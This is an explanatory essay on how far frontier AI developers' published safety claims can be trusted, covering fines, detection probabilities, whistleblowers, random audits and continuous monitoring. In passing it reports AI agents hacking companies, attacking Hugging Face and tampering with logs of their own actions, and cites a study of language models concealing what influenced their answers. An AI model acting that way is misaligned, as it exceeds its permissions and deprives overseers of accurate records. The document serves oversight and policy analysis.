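Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that a different bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would "bite even the sector's largest companies". For the developer in this example, the fine would be 0.7% of revenue, so it would be a serious penalty only if the violation lasted a long time. A court might have to decide whether a false sentence in a report counts as a violation for one day or for every day until the developer corrects it. If it counts for every day, a false claim that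 stood for almost 29 months, as MORSECORP's score of 104 did, could cost nearly $900 million.

A penalty deters more if it also takes away the gain. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) models a state that has signed an arms control treaty and profits from cheating only if inspectors miss it. Under that model, a 52% chance of detection would be enough to deter the developer in the third row of the table, which gains $96 million and faces a $90 million fine. If the developer kept the gain when caught, even certain detection would not deter it.

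But detection doesn't always lead to a penalty. The government may be unable to prove that the developer knew its report was false, or may settle for a fraction of the maximum. If only half of detected falsehoods led to the full $90 million fine, the required chance of detection in the first example would double to 21%.

Wrongful accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest developer had a 5% chance of being wrongly fined $90 million, honesty would cost it an extra $4.5 million on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter dishonesty would rise from 11% to 16%. This is a real concern in security, where competent assessors can disagree about whether a company meets a requirement.

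Regulators can also encourage developers to confess violations by offering a lower fine for confession. In a 1994 paper, the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a regulator can do this without weakening deterrence much. Suppose the fine is $90 million and the chance of detection is 20%, so a violator would pay $18 million on average. If the fine for confessing is $17 million, confessing saves a violator $1 million on average, but a company deciding whether to break the rule still faces almost the same expected fine. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation.

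A lower fine for developers that confess works only if confessing doesn't bring larger losses, such as lawsuits or lost customers. Developers also have to find a problem before they can confess to it. Anthropic discovered that its models had hacked three companies only when it searched its old records. A lower fine would give other developers little reason to do such a search if nobody else was likely to find the problem.

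### What the formula leaves out

A company can lose more from a damaged reputation than from a fine, but this depends on who the victims are. In research summarised by Mirova, an investment firm, lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty that firms bore for fraud, because fraud harms people who do business with the firm. Pollution mostly harms people who don't. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, so little of the fall can be attributed to lost reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reached the same conclusion using more recent cases.

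Reputation is probably weakest as a deterrent to exaggeration when the risks are gravest. If a developer exaggerates how accurately its model summarises contracts, the customers it cheats may leave. But if it exaggerates its defences against weight theft or biological misuse, most of the potential victims, like those of a polluter, have never paid it anything. Customers might still infer that a company that lies about one risk also lies about its product, and frontier developers get far more press attention than most polluters.

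Lawsuits add to the expected loss, but most plaintiffs have to show that they suffered harm. If a developer makes a false claim about protection from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, investors may be the only victims who can sue.

The formula also treats a company as one decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on a release date gains immediately from a false report, while shareholders may pay the fine years after the manager has left. Other employees may refuse to sign a false report, or may expose one, even if it harms them. The chance of detection depends heavily on their willingness to speak. Suppose five employees know that a report is false, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling a regulator. The chance that at least one does is 41%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells falls to just under 10%, which is too low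 to deter the developer even in the $9.6 million example.

Finally, fines don't deter mistakes that nobody knows about. The engineer who had never heard of the second cluster would give the same wrong answer however large the fine. A heavier fine could even discourage managers from looking for such mistakes, unless the law also punishes careless statements.

### Five conditions for trusting a self-report

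A reader can rarely estimate the numbers in the formula, but can ask whether a claim meets these conditions:

- The claim is precise enough that someone could show it to be false.
- The evidence outlasts the event. An outsider who arrives a year later needs records made at the time, stored where neither managers nor the company's own models can alter them. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticises the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records.
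- Insiders are free to speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that a whistleblower programme would make other AI rules more effective by exposing violations. The programme would have to attract tips and also be able to process them.
- There is a real chance that someone outside the company will check.
- A false claim would cost the developer more than it gained.

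A claim that fails several of these conditions may still be true, but readers have little reason to believe it just because the developer published it. Admissions that damage the developer need less support. A claim can meet all five conditions and still be an honest mistake, though precise claims and good records make such mistakes easier to find.

### Testing five kinds of claim

| Claim | Who could expose a false one today | How far to rely on it |
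|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Anyone with the same model, test and settings | Fairly far for the number, much less for conclusions about safety |
| Safeguard strength | Skilled attackers testing the public product | Moderately for public products, little for internal versions |
| Security of model weights | A few employees, or a thief | Very little, except for admissions of weakness |
| Internal use of models | Employees, and assessors working inside the company | Little, unless an outside assessor has seen the records |
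| Adherence to the framework | Employees, and a reviewer with access to records of decisions | Somewhat, if the developer says which version it followed |

**Evaluation scores** are usually precise. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test called HarmBench. Developers often withhold the prompts and the judges' instructions, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly. But someone who runs a similar test on a public model and gets 60% has good reason to question the reported score.

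The conclusion a developer draws from a score is harder to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish a descriptive claim, such as the 94%, from the claim that a model is safe enough to release. They find that developers publish the least evidence for the most consequential claims. For example, developers who report that outside testers found a model gave no dangerous help with weapons almost never publish the test protocol or the threshold for "dangerous".

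**Safeguard strength** is partly visible to outsiders, who can attack a public product and publish what they find. But a precise refusal rate can still give the wrong impression. If a model refuses 99% of attempts to get around its safeguards, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A report is more useful if it describes how much time and skill the testers used and whether they got through.

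Outsiders also can't see whether the same safeguards protect the versions that employees use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 0% for outside verification of its safeguards. The developer had said it might show outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, but had not promised to let anyone verify that the safeguards worked.

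A developer's own report on **weight security** meets almost none of the conditions for relying on it. Developers describe their defences vaguely, partly for good reasons, and few people inside the company know the details. A successful thief would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. The developer may hold good evidence, such as access logs, but outsiders don't see it. Readers can rely more on Anthropic's admission in August that its security for its more capable models was not good enough.

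**Internal use of models** is similarly hidden, though assessors have begun to examine it, as METR did at Anthropic. Outsiders may also notice if a model escapes and attacks someone else's computers, as Hugging Face did, but this shouldn't be relied on for verification. A report of no incidents is only as reliable as the developer's monitoring, which readers usually can't judge.

**Adherence to the framework** should be easier to check because the rules are public, but the rules also change. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with the developers' own explanations. The explanations did not clearly identify 64% of the important changes, or 30% if naming the general subject of a change counts as identifying it. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers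 were more likely to leave these out of their explanations than changes that strengthened one.

An AI system did the first round of classification, and Zhu individually reviewed only about a third of the 710 results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A missing explanation also doesn't prove that a developer meant to hide anything. The people who write a summary may not know about every edit, and readers can usually compare the old and new texts themselves. That comparison is harder when the old text is gone, and Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a document without changing the version label.

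A developer's claim that it followed its framework means little unless the developer says which version it followed and what had changed. California requires developers to justify significant changes, and the FRONTIER Act would too. Zhu argues for a list of every change instead, since a developer writing a justification can leave out changes it would rather not discuss. Anthropic has come closest to this by publishing marked-up copies of its recent revisions. An outside reviewer should judge whether managers obeyed the rules. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have committed to commissioning such reviews, according to *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

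### Are defence contractors a fair comparison?

Frontier AI developers differ from defence contractors in ways that could make their reports more reliable. There are far fewer of them. Twelve have published the kind of framework that Zhu studied, while about 80,000 contractors hold sensitive government information. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Journalists, researchers and competitors study every major AI release, but hardly anyone outside the Pentagon is likely to ask about the security of a 60-person machining company. The developers can also afford specialists who understand the requirements.

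AI developers also have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which are their own most valuable property, whereas a contractor mainly guards the government's secrets. This should make developers more willing to spend money on security, but it doesn't make them more willing to admit that their security is poor.

AI developers, unlike contractors, also have no settled standard to report against, so a developer's claim that its safeguards are "adequate" is much harder to disprove than a contractor's score of 110.

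AI developers and contractors have similar reasons to misreport. Contractors needed a score to win work, and AI developers need to release models before their competitors do. In both industries, outsiders cannot see the important facts, and the people reporting them have to interpret unclear rules. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by a member of Fathom, argues that the public relies almost entirely on what developers "racing to justify billions in investment" choose to disclose. Fathom promotes licensed outside verifiers, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about commercial pressure is hard to dispute.

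Three-quarters of inspected contractors fell short of a particular list of requirements. AI developers have no equivalent list, so we can't use the contractors' failure rates to estimate how many AI developers' reports are false.

The lessons about how false claims arise and survive do apply to frontier AI developers, because they don't depend on the size or number of companies. Organisations can sincerely misjudge their own security, or resolve doubtful points in their own favour without technically lying. A false claim can stand for years if nobody checks it.

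Because there are so few frontier AI developers, an assessor may have only two or three as clients, and each has more power over it than any one client has over an assessor with 200. One false report from a leading developer could also mislead the public about a model that hundreds of millions of people use, whereas a false score from one contractor in 80,000 has little effect on the whole industry.

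### Combining self-reports with outside checks

Nobody can independently check every sentence that a developer publishes. The practical question is which claims to check, and when.

In **random audits**, the developer writes the report and auditors test a sample of its claims. Suppose a report contains 50 important claims, auditors check ten at random, and they have an 80% chance of recognising a false one. Each false claim then has a 16% chance of being caught. A $90 million fine would deter a developer that stood to gain $9.6 million from a false claim, but if the gain were $96 million, the fine would have to exceed $600 million.

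The audits must be hard to predict. Avenhaus describes ticket inspectors in Munich who collected only about half their cost in fines. The inspection rate was roughly in line with the theory, but regular fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Similarly, a developer that knows which cluster the auditors will visit can bring that one into compliance and neglect the others. The regulator should still announce how strict its inspections will be. In one of Avenhaus's models, an inspector who credibly commits to a strict enough test can induce full compliance, whereas some cheating persists without that commitment.

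Auditors also shouldn't choose what to check based only on what the developer reports. If reporting a problem makes an audit more likely, developers have a reason to stay silent. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem in language models that report which factors influenced their answers. Setting aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report made honesty more advantageous than total concealment in almost every case. Partial concealment might still be more advantageous than honesty, and companies may not behave like language models, but reserving some random checks would be a small burden.

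Repeated audits are more likely than a single audit to catch a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of detecting a fault in a control they inspect. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69% chance. The paper recommends better detection and targeting rather than more auditors. But in its example, perfect detection in the eight inspected controls would raise the chance for one audit only to 40%, while inspecting all 20 with the existing methods would raise it to 80%. Inspecting every control would be impractical for 80,000 contractors but may be affordable for a dozen AI developers.

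**Checking only the most serious claims** would use scarce assessors where a false report could do the most damage. Fines and random checks are also least likely to be enough for these claims, because an honest answer may delay a release the longest. An assessor would have to check every such claim before the developer relied on it.

The weakness is that somebody has to decide which claims are grave, and a developer that decides for itself can avoid a check by giving its model a lower risk rating. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's own judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy determined whether extra safeguards were necessary. It would be safer to require checks for events that a developer can't easily reinterpret, such as a release or a training run above a certain size.

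Some evidence may be too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that researchers show such evidence to confidential reviewers. If that is impossible, the researchers could still mention the claim the evidence supports, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues designed this rule for papers at an academic conference, but readers of a system card could apply it too.

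**Continuous monitoring** shortens the time between a violation and its discovery. Avenhaus models a site that faces a thorough inspection at the end of the year and lighter ones before then. A violator gains more the longer it goes undetected. If the penalty exceeds what it could gain in a year, the final inspection alone deters violations, and the interim inspections only add false alarms. If the penalty is smaller, interim inspections are useful.

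AI systems can do harm within days, which is a further reason to check often. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for several days in July, and a yearly audit could only have described the damage afterwards. Monitoring suits facts that software can record, such as who has accessed the weights, which version of a model customers are using and how quickly a shutdown works. It can't show whether a safety framework is adequate. It also depends on records that the developer's systems produce, and the agents in the July attack tampered with the logs of their own actions.

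These designs work best together because they cover different claims. Assessors could check the highest-stakes claims before every release, sample the rest at random and monitor whatever changes daily. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this combination, but it doesn't require random checks. Adding them would cost little compared with continuous monitoring, and it would give developers a reason to be accurate even about claims they don't expect anyone to check.
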